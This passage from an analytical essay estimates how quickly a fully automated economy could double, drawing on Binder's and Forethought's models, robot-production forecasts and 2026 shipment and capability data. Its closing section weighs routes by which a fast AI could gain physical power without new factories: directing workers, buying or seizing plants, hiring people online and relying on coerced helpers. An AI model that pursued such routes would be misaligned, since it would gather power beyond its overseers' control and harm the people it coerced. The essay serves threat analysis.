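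Forethought rightly gives this method less weight than the first. Payback time measures how profitable the first robots would be, but their earnings can't buy more robots until there are factories to make them. Robots also wouldn't earn human-level wages for long once there were many of them. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and its summary gives two estimates, "on the order of a year" and, for the real world, "a few years".

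### The input-output method

Binder's estimate covers the whole supply chain. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

An imaginary economy with two sectors shows how the method works. A machine shop uses 50 machines to make 100 new ones a year. Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel, so the shop needs 1,000 tonnes a year, which a steelworks makes with another 50 machines. The economy therefore needs all 100 machines to make 100 more in a year, a growth rate of 1 a year. Counting only the shop's machines would give a rate of 2, because the shop makes 50 machines in six months. If a tenth of all the machines wear out each year, ten of the new ones are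 replacements and the growth rate falls from 1 to 0.9.

Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between sectors. If 80 were in the shop and 20 in the steelworks, the steelworks would make enough steel for only 40 new machines a year.

For any number of sectors, the equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each sector. *A* holds the inputs that each sector uses up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for its worn-out capital, and *B* the capital it needs to have in place. In the example, the equation for machines is 100 = 0 + 10 + *g* × 100, so *g* is again 0.9. The self-reproduction rate is the value of *g* at which all the sectors can grow at the same rate with nothing left over. John von Neumann worked out how to find it, and the solution also gives the best mix of sectors.

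*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, applies this to 398 sectors of the American economy, using 2017 data. It assumes that robots and computers replace every worker and that all other production methods stay the same. The table adds one complication at a time. The "round-the-clock" columns allow for ordinary stoppages such as maintenance and tool changes, and the "non-stop" columns assume that no machine ever stops.

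| Included in the estimate | Round-the-clock rate (a year) | Doubling time (months) | Non-stop rate (a year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 | 1.26 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 | 1.20 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 14 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 | 0.57 | 15 |

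Binder later gave each sector its own lag, using his estimates of AI-shortened building and delivery times. This version gives a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of just over 12 months. The rate is higher than the 0.59 in the table partly because it leaves out the costlier mining and energy.

Such an economy would look very different from today's. Construction would grow from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

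The method's great advantage is that its figures come from existing factories. Its main weakness is that it averages over whole sectors, which can contain both parts that are easy to expand and parts that are very hard to expand. The result also depends more on the price of robots and computing than Binder's summary suggests. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, but in the first part of his series, that increase lowers the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months.

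### Factories designed for growth

Today's factories suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. In the third part of his series, Binder asked how much faster industry could grow if builders chose methods for an economy with cheap robots, using only technology that exists or once existed.

| Production methods | Rate (a year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with AI-shortened lags | 0.68 | 12 |
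| Without the things only human workers need | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more robot labour | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| The same, with equipment as cheap as Binder thinks possible | 1.41 | 6 |
| Best methods from five different years since 1947, without human needs and with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 |

A fully automated industry could do without the things only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and truck cabs. Binder is most confident about this change. The industry could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life as a negligible part of the total, so building two less durable machines now would support faster growth than building one durable machine.

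Binder calculates that the rate at which the American economy could reproduce itself if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Firms spent those decades replacing workers with machinery, so each tonne of steel now takes fewer people but more capital. If robots made labour cheap again, some of the old methods would be better for fast growth.

Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in about four to eight months. Some of the inputs are not based on measurements. The AI model Claude set the limits on cheaper equipment by listing the main components of each type of capital, judging which could be lighter or less durable, and picking a figure. Using these limits instead of a milder assumption raises the rate only from 1.28 to 1.41. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of scarcer ore and fuel for the redesigned economy, which is a larger gap.

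### What delay does to growth

A construction lag slows growth because new capital comes from what the economy produced in the past, when it was smaller. Suppose an economy has an amount of capital *K*, and each unit makes *a* units of new capital a year. If new capital takes *L* years to start working, then

*K*′(*t*) = *a* × *K*(*t* − *L*).

To find the growth rate, try *K* = e<sup>*gt*</sup>. The left side becomes *g* × e<sup>*gt*</sup> and the right side *a* × e<sup>*g*(*t* − *L*)</sup>. Dividing both by e<sup>*gt*</sup> leaves

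*g* = *a* × e<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

The equation is easiest to solve by trial and error because *g* appears on both sides. The table compares capital at Binder's productivity of 0.79 to capital ten times as productive.

| Lag (*L*) | Growth when *a* = 0.79 | Doubling time (months) | Growth when *a* = 7.9 | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 12 | 3.39 | 2.5 |
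| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 | 2.39 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 | 1.60 | 5 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 22 | 1.02 | 8 |

With a two-year lag, making capital ten times as productive raises the growth rate only from 0.37 to 1.02 per year. With a six-month lag, the same improvement raises it from 0.59 to 2.39.

As growth speeds up, shortening lags becomes more important than raising productivity. This happens when *gL* passes 1, or when the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times. At the lower productivity, cutting the lag from two years to six months helps about as much as making capital 2.4 times as productive. At the higher productivity, the same cut helps as much as making capital 36 times as productive. A fast AI would therefore gain a lot at first from designing better machines, but later it would gain more from finding faster ways to build them.

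*L* is the average lag across everything the builders buy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that builders pay for a factory gradually, so the typical girder or machine goes unused for about half the construction time. A two-year lag therefore corresponds to a four-year build, which is slow for most factories but normal for a chip factory. When only buildings are slow, delays reduce growth less in Binder's full model than in this equation. If buildings take two years to become useful and equipment arrives instantly, the model's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 instead of 0.37.

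### Learning curves

Growth would also accelerate if robots and factories became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience making them. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are about 3 doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and up to 10 for chemicals and energy. Forethought expects 1 to 5 for robots.

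Suppose industry takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total time approaches six years, at which point industry would be infinitely large under this formula.

Construction lags would slow this down long before then. Halving the cost of capital doubles *a*, so four halvings raise it from 0.79 to 12.6. If the lag stays at six months, growth reaches only 2.9 per year, which means doubling about every three months. Growing much faster would require builders to shorten the lag as well as cut costs.

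Forethought also extended the curve until robots were using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 100 watts each, that would be 10<sup>14</sup> robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots ever made. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on a cautious learning curve, a few hours on a middling one and less than a second on an optimistic one. At least the optimistic extrapolation clearly goes too far, because nobody could move the parts for a factory in under a second. Forethought acknowledges that factories and infrastructure might also improve more slowly than robots and hold them back.

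### Energy payback

Every machine takes energy to make, which limits how fast industry can grow, regardless of prices or wages. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and supplies 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most a tenth a day, so it would take at least a week to double.

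With current technology this is a severe limit. In an economy powered entirely by today's large solar plants, Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity generation, including its supply chain. That alone keeps the growth rate below 0.64 a year, and the needs of other sectors reduce it to 0.48.

In the fourth part of his series, he worked out how much engineering improvements could shorten the payback time. His solar panels are thin plastic film stapled to the ground, with iron-air batteries to store power for the night. Everything lasts one year instead of 25. Including transmission over 1,000 kilometres, the system takes 0.90 megajoules to build per watt of continuous supply. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. Once he added the factories that make the system and the time they take to build, the shortest possible doubling time was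 16 days. His four designs range from 9 to 23 days.

This result removes one reason for thinking that industry could never double in weeks. It doesn't show that industry could double that fast, because something else may be slower. In Binder's model of today's methods, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He thinks robots and chips might be harder to speed up than energy, and harder to analyse.

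The design is also speculative. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has to last a year but has so far run for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped with the design and estimated the lightest workable plant for each of 36 manufacturing processes. Ignoring construction time, the system could double in about 13 days with those plants, compared with about a week if the plants took no energy to build. Heavier plants would lengthen the doubling time. The estimate for delivery vehicles looks especially optimistic, since today's trucking industry takes 19 times as long as estimated to handle as much energy, in the form of goods, as went into building it.

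### Flies, rats and bacteria

Living things already copy themselves much faster than factories do. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest doubling time for a bacterial cell at about 500 seconds. Forethought doubts that anything so simple could build complex machines, so it looks at animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population can double in about a day. A rat population can double in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could eventually multiply.

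Animal growth rates are an odd upper bound for industry, because evolution did not select for building factories quickly. They show that some systems can double that fast, and machines might double faster. But laboratory flies eat sugar and yeast that somebody else produced, while a whole economy has to produce its own inputs. Duckweed is a better comparison because it grows from light, air and dissolved minerals, and the fastest kinds double in less than a day. However, an economy also needs structures that can carry electricity across a country or support a crane, which duckweed cannot do.

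*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says only that industry could expand as fast as a fruit fly population if people can build useful robots that copy themselves at that rate. Biology provides little evidence about whether they can. Forethought expects the fastest growth to come from microscopic machines, because small objects take less time to build, but someone would first have to invent them, probably through many rounds of experiments.

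### Chips, ore and fuel

Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's economy. The lag equation suggests that he is right to discount the delay in opening chip factories at moderate growth rates but may be wrong to do so at high ones. An economy growing at rate *g* has to invest ahead of its needs, so a sector with lag *L* takes e<sup>*gL*</sup> times as much investment as it would without the lag. Suppose chip factories would take 0.5% of output if they opened instantly, but have an average lag of two years. They would then take about 2% of output at a growth rate of 0.68 per year, and 27% at a rate of 2 per year.

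That also assumes the economy can expand every part of the supply chain. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* says ASML makes about 65 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines a year, with waits of 12 to 18 months. It argues that AI engineers could do little to speed up the grinding of the optics, but it describes a world without humanoid robots. In a fully automated industry, robots could build and staff more optics workshops, though each mirror might still take as long to finish.

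The amount of computing each robot needs is just as uncertain. Binder assumes a robot needs about as much as a human brain, in which case one $425,000 server can replace about 130 workers. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, one server would replace only one or two workers, and computing would no longer be a minor cost.

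**Ore** quality falls as mining continues, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This and similar increases for other metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Copper could become a serious difficulty in an economy ten times today's size. The ore would then contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, and would be close to the point where the metal is scattered through ordinary rock and takes at least 100 times as much energy to extract. But aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

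Fuel is a bigger constraint. People have already extracted about half of the world's recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. Switching entirely to nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would lower it to 0.50. Solar power with four hours of battery storage would lower it to 0.45, a doubling time of 18 months. Four hours of storage doesn't last the night, so an economy with solar power around the clock would grow even more slowly unless batteries became much cheaper.

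The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also warns that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to increase production 30-fold. That is probably true, but a 30-fold increase is nearly five doublings. Even with that limit, an automated industry could grow very fast for several years and build an enormous amount of machinery before it had to change its materials.

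### Demand, and whether it will happen

Fast doubling also requires demand for all these machines. Binder calculates that if half of the output went to consumers, the economy would double every 20 months instead of about every year. He doesn't expect consumer demand to run out early on, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Governments that feared each other could keep buying weapons for much longer. He also expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

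Growth could still level off. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a population of humanoid robots that help to make more of themselves. Even after the robots have taken over most of the production, negative feedback can keep their numbers stable. Shortages could cause such feedback, as could owners having enough robots. Standard growth theory instead predicts that growth will accelerate if automation lets labour grow along with capital and some of that labour goes into finding new ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that doubling all the inputs would then more than double output. Epoch AI calls this strong but not conclusive evidence, since other bottlenecks may have shaped past growth.

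A few jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That growth would be possible only if the freed workers could learn the remaining task and lived near enough to do it. It would fail if the task needed rare skills, such as aligning the mirrors in a lithography machine.

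Current trends in robot production don't measure how fast robots could build robots, because people still do the building. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but it reached only about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of industrial robot arms, which do useful work, has been doubling about every eight years.

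A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the calculations, which assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. Binder argues separately that incentives make an explosion likely. If one country banned the robots, another could grow rich and powerful by allowing them, so he thinks someone would. That is a good reason to expect governments and companies to try. To succeed, they would first need robots that can do the work of electricians, miners and maintenance crews, and input-output tables can't show when those will exist.

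## How long would today's economy take to reach that rate?

Even with full automation, the American economy would probably take four or five years to double its physical output. The second doubling would take about two more years, and later ones would get closer to a year each. The first doubling is slow because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but too few of the machines and metals needed to build more machines.

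Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which five make machines and 95 make consumer goods. Each of the five makes one new machine a year, and every new machine does the same. The economy reaches 200 machines after about three years, 400 after another 13 months and 800 about ten months after that. The machine-making part grows at a constant rate, but at first it is too small to add much to the total.

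### Binder's transition model

Binder modelled this transition using the same 2017 American data as for his long-run estimate, but grouped it into 71 industries to keep the calculation manageable. In the model, a planner decides how much each industry produces and where to install new capital. No industry can produce more than its installed capacity allows. New factories can use only the steel, machinery and other goods left over after the planner has supplied consumers and existing industries and replaced worn-out equipment. Consumption never falls below today's level, and net exports stay fixed.

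The planner's final goal makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, the best long-run plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the final product only near the end, as a driver on a long journey detours to reach a motorway. A planner who wanted drones and one who wanted houses would both spend the first years building machine tools and steelworks.

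In the model, production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder measures the size of the economy by energy output, since everything else needs energy. The table gives the years needed if new capital starts working immediately.

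| Energy output, compared with today | Equipment used as much as now | Equipment used almost continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With almost continuous use, the third doubling takes about 13 months, close to the long-run doubling time of just under 12 months in this version of the model. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries.

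Construction lags make the first doubling much slower. If large structures take six months to build and equipment takes about five weeks, the average lag is between 0.3 and 0.5 years, and energy output first doubles after about four years instead of 2.4. The added delay is longer than the average lag, probably because several kinds of capital have to be built one after another. Builders need machine tools to equip a turbine factory and turbines to equip a power station, and they wait at each step.

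Taking apart existing buildings and machines would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of the surplus is in things like housing and shops, which are of little use for making steel. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of it, they would save a few months at most. In the Second World War, converted factories helped raise American tank production 89-fold in three years, but tanks were a small part of the economy, and multiplying one product is much easier than doubling everything.

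### The effect of saving

In the fastest version of the model, people consume no more than they do today while output multiplies. Investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't think a real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he also tried capping the share of output the planner can invest. These results assume almost continuous use of equipment.

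| Most that the planner can invest | Average lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Half a year | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| No cap | One year | 5.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 50% of output | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% of output | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% of output | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% of output | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

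Raising the cap above about 70% makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Lowering the cap from 50% to 30% delays the first doubling by about a year, and adding six months of lag delays it by about a year and a half.

A simpler model helps to explain why saving has such a modest effect. Suppose an automated sector with capital *K* reinvests everything and grows at rate *g*, while the ordinary economy, with output *Y*, gives it a share *s* of that output each year. Then

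*K*′ = *gK* + *sY*.

Starting from nothing, the sector has capital *K* = (*sY*/*g*) × (e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1) after *t* years. If an economy needs κ units of capital for each unit of yearly output, the automated sector matches the ordinary economy when *K* = κ*Y*, which takes

*t* = ln(1 + *g*κ/*s*) / *g*.

The United States now invests roughly 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and housing. With *g* at 0.6 and κ at 3, investing that share gives a first doubling in about four and a half years. Investing 1% takes under nine years and 0.1% about twelve and a half, because each tenfold cut in investment adds less than four years. A fairly small group could therefore build an enormous industry within a decade or so, provided it could buy everything it needed and nobody stopped it.

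### Assumptions from the first day

The model's timeline begins when AI and robots can already do every job in the supply chain. Several of the model's other assumptions also affect the first doubling.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every job | The four years have not begun |
| Investors immediately put money into the right industries | The first doubling takes longer |
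| Automated builders are already as quick as they will later become | The first doubling takes longer |
| Production methods stay as they were in 2017 | Better methods would probably shorten it |
| The economy starts with today's mix of industries | It would be shorter if firms had already built more robots and machinery |
| The country can't import more machines than it does now | Buying them abroad would shorten it for one country, but not for the world |

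The first assumption is by far the most important. Binder expects a few years of slow adoption to matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether suitable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the century, but that delay would be decisive for someone with a three-month lead over a rival.

The planner in the model also has perfect foresight, so a fast AI could not beat these times just by allocating steel and machine tools better. It would have to find better production methods or shorten the lags. Human managers would probably do worse than the planner, because they would misjudge which shortages were coming and bid against each other for the same machines. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers, and thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom.

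### A forecast from gears and factories

Denain and Rivière instead studied the early years by counting the parts in a robot. Most parts, such as cameras and batteries, are already so plentiful that making a hundred times the about 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would hardly strain the supply. The exception is precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints that turn a motor's high speed into enough force to lift a limb.

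Their typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, so the supply of either would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought them all. Robots with very dexterous hands would lower that limit. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. But many warehouse jobs need only a simple gripper.

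Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The assembly plants look manageable too. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

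They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when current trends would have brought production to about 200,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, even at the fastest Chinese pace. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers. These estimates, which take the supply of parts into account, are more cautious than the 10 to 30 million they get by applying only the growth rates of wartime industries.

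The forecast leaves out robots that build robots, because these would matter only after factories had made a large number of capable ones. This omission is probably minor for the first plants. Twenty plants need fewer than 200,000 people in total, a large country could find that many without robots, and most of the wait is for buildings and equipment. Robots could still help by working through the night. The omission becomes serious after the first few waves of production, when everything is in short supply at once.

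Denain and Rivière also don't model a superintelligent manager, which might order gear-cutting machines well before anyone else saw the shortage coming, or redesign the robot to use fewer scarce reducers. Humanoids may not be the best design either. Binder points out that factories could mount tools directly on robotic arms. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 arms a year, so the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids doesn't cap robot labour.

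### Production in 2026

Humanoid production has stayed close to the path this forecast assumes. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. They shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The third-quarter pace equals 64,000 a year, about an eighth of the reducer ceiling. If production now doubled every nine months, it would pass 200,000 a year towards the end of 2027.

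ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. At the current growth rate, that gap equals only about half a year of growth.

How buyers use the robots matters more here. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13%, or about 3,000 robots, and logistics took 5%. DIGITIMES attributes most of the latest growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. Rising shipments therefore show that makers can expand production, but they are weak evidence of how soon robots could run a steelworks.

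### What robots can do now

The best robots can now do some real factory work, but only a narrow range of it. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 reports some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
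|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At that success rate, a robot handling one bracket a minute would need somebody to step in about every 25 minutes. It could still save labour in a factory with people nearby, but a fully automated factory would need robots that could also correct the mistakes.

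General-purpose language models can also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a test in which each model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks after some practice. Their success depends heavily on the method of control. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they must move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle the movements.

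Robots went from 0% to 93% on a task in one generation of models, so it would be unwise to assume that they will stay this limited for long. But Binder's timeline starts only when machines can also repair a furnace or wire a substation, and results on tasks with brackets and dustpans give little idea of when that will be.

### The first three years

Some people expect the expansion to be much slower even after that. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The participant compares this to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will still take years to spread because factories and regulatory approval take time.

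This view conflicts with the faster forecasts mostly after the third year. Suppose that by then the world has made 4 million capable humanoids and is making 7.5 million a year. If production kept doubling every year, the total would reach 100 million a little over six years after the start. If it doubled every three years, the current average across all kinds of robot, the total would reach 100 million about nine years after the start. The difference between the forecasts depends largely on whether robots speed up the building of more robots, which Binder includes and Denain and Rivière leave out.

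For the first three years, the two methods give fairly similar numbers. If humanoid production stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then climbed steadily to the plausible range, the world would have made about three to five million by the end of 2030. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year, which, at one doubling a year, suggests roughly 10 million after three years, and fewer with construction lags. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't independently confirm either estimate, since both methods assume almost unlimited demand for robots that nobody can yet make.

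Both also imply that the first year goes largely into building capacity, and that robots then number in the millions, not the hundreds of millions. If each robot did the work of three people by working around the clock, three to five million would replace 9 to 15 million workers, roughly the size of the American manufacturing workforce. That would add a lot of industrial labour, but with realistic lags energy output would still not have doubled. An AI that wanted more power than this within three years would have to get much of it from existing machines and people.

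## Which routes to physical power need no new factories?

A fast AI could start using existing workers and machines within days. Using them better might raise industrial output several times over within a few years, but further growth would need new factories. A machine small enough to copy itself in a laboratory might be an exception, though nobody knows how long it would take to invent one.

| Route | Wait it avoids | Wait that remains | Limit without new construction |
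|---|---|---|---|
| Directing human workers | Building robots | Hiring, practice and the speed of human hands | Perhaps 3 to 10 times today's output |
| Taking over existing machines | Building and equipping plants | Consent, contracts or control | What already exists |
| Acting through software | Nearly everything, if the equipment is connected | The machine's own working speed | Connected machines at full capacity |
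| Small machines that copy themselves | Building large factories | Inventing them | Energy, raw materials and heat |

### Directing human workers

An AI without capable robots can still tell people what to do. In Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that follows manual workers through their phones' cameras and microphones and advises them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as a human, it could give each of 1,000 workers as much attention as a human supervisor gives a single worker.

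Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down to 10.

| Factor | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | Two studies imply that workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 and 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Three papers imply that firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
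| More manual workers | 2 | A guess at how many office workers would switch once AI did their jobs |

The first factor would require AI advice to make the average worker slightly better than someone three standard deviations above the mean. If ability follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. With the lowest measured figures for workers and firms, and no new workers, the gain is only 2.7.

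The factors may also overlap. Some firms are more productive because they hire and train better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the improvement twice. Machines also limit the total. One reader of the essay pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, and estimated that light manufacturing runs about 100 of the week's 168 hours. Running those light manufacturing factories non-stop would raise their output by at most 68%.

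The weak-links formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose labour is half of costs and σ is ½. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, supply four times as much labour, but output rises to only 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6 times its original level. If better management then triples output, the total is 4.8 times the original level, compared with 12 times if output grew in proportion to labour.

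Doubling the manual workforce would be hard too. In a country with as many office workers as manual workers, every office worker would have to switch. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber other workers, so the manual workforce would not double even if all the others switched. Some office workers would probably choose unemployment benefits over manual work.

The estimate could also be too low. Another study that Forethought cites measures performance in dollars and finds that workers two standard deviations above the median are seven times as productive. If a few workers are that much better, the others have more to gain. Poor countries may have more room for improvement than the United States, although bad roads and unreliable electricity would hold back even a well-advised worker.

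So far, measured gains from AI advice are much smaller than a doubling. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which a chatbot raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15%. Less experienced agents gained up to 30% and highly skilled ones almost nothing, which fits Forethought's idea that AI brings ordinary workers closer to the best. These agents worked at desks, however, and *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that research on AI assistance typically covers desk work, with a study of factory workers as a notable exception.

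Companies have already tried guiding factory workers with augmented reality, which displays instructions over the worker's view of a machine, but early trials failed to spread. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that success depends less on the headsets than on recognising each piece of equipment and connecting to its data. A much better AI could help with both. But it could not give workers the muscle memory for a new task, so it would have to allow time for more practice whenever it changed the process.

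The need for **consent** could also cause delay. In Asterisk's debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would refuse. Many might still agree if the pay was good and the work looked ordinary, since delivery drivers already follow routes chosen by software.

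AI agents can already hire people for small jobs. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 for this purpose, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that one of them earned $70 for holding a sign in Budapest for two hours, though an artist had placed that order. A researcher who examined 779 listings found that 87% were labelled as posted by humans and only 72 listings as posted by AI agents. Nobody can check these labels. The site shows that an AI can find a worker quickly, but running a steelworks takes thousands of people who turn up every day.

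Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who argues the other side of the debate, guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If automation reduced that number to thousands, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough to keep an AI running. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, and an AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody at that mine.

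### Taking over existing machines

An AI could gain control of existing machines by paying for them, persuading their owners or seizing them. Renting time in a working plant might take days. Buying a large company usually takes months, because shareholders and regulators have to approve the sale. Seizing a plant could be faster, but the owners would resist and the staff might leave.

Money could buy a lot of existing capacity. In 2022, 1% of American manufacturing's physical capital was worth $54 billion, less than TSMC plans to spend on new capacity in 2026. Owners would want a higher price if they knew the buyer was in a hurry.

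Taking over a plant adds nothing to the world's total capacity, but it can change the balance of power faster than building one. Suppose two rivals have 100 plants each. If one builds 50 more, it leads by 150 to 100, whereas if it takes 50 from the other, it leads by 150 to 50.

Some existing machines could do much more with better AI. A reader of Forethought's essay argued that Tesla's cars would already drive themselves if human-level AI were available, and that drones could make immediate use of it too. Factories worldwide also have more than four million industrial robots, roughly the number of humanoids that might exist by the end of 2030. Industrial robots with suitable sensors and controls could receive new software within days. But most industrial robots are bolted to the floor and equipped for one job. Using them to make a different product may require new tools and a new layout,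 and refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

Stocks of materials are quicker to use, but they run out. A factory that normally uses 100 tonnes of copper a month could double its output for six months with a stockpile of 600 tonnes, if its machines could keep up. To sustain that output afterwards, it would need a larger regular supply. According to another reader of the essay, a new mine takes an average of 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction, after more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies.

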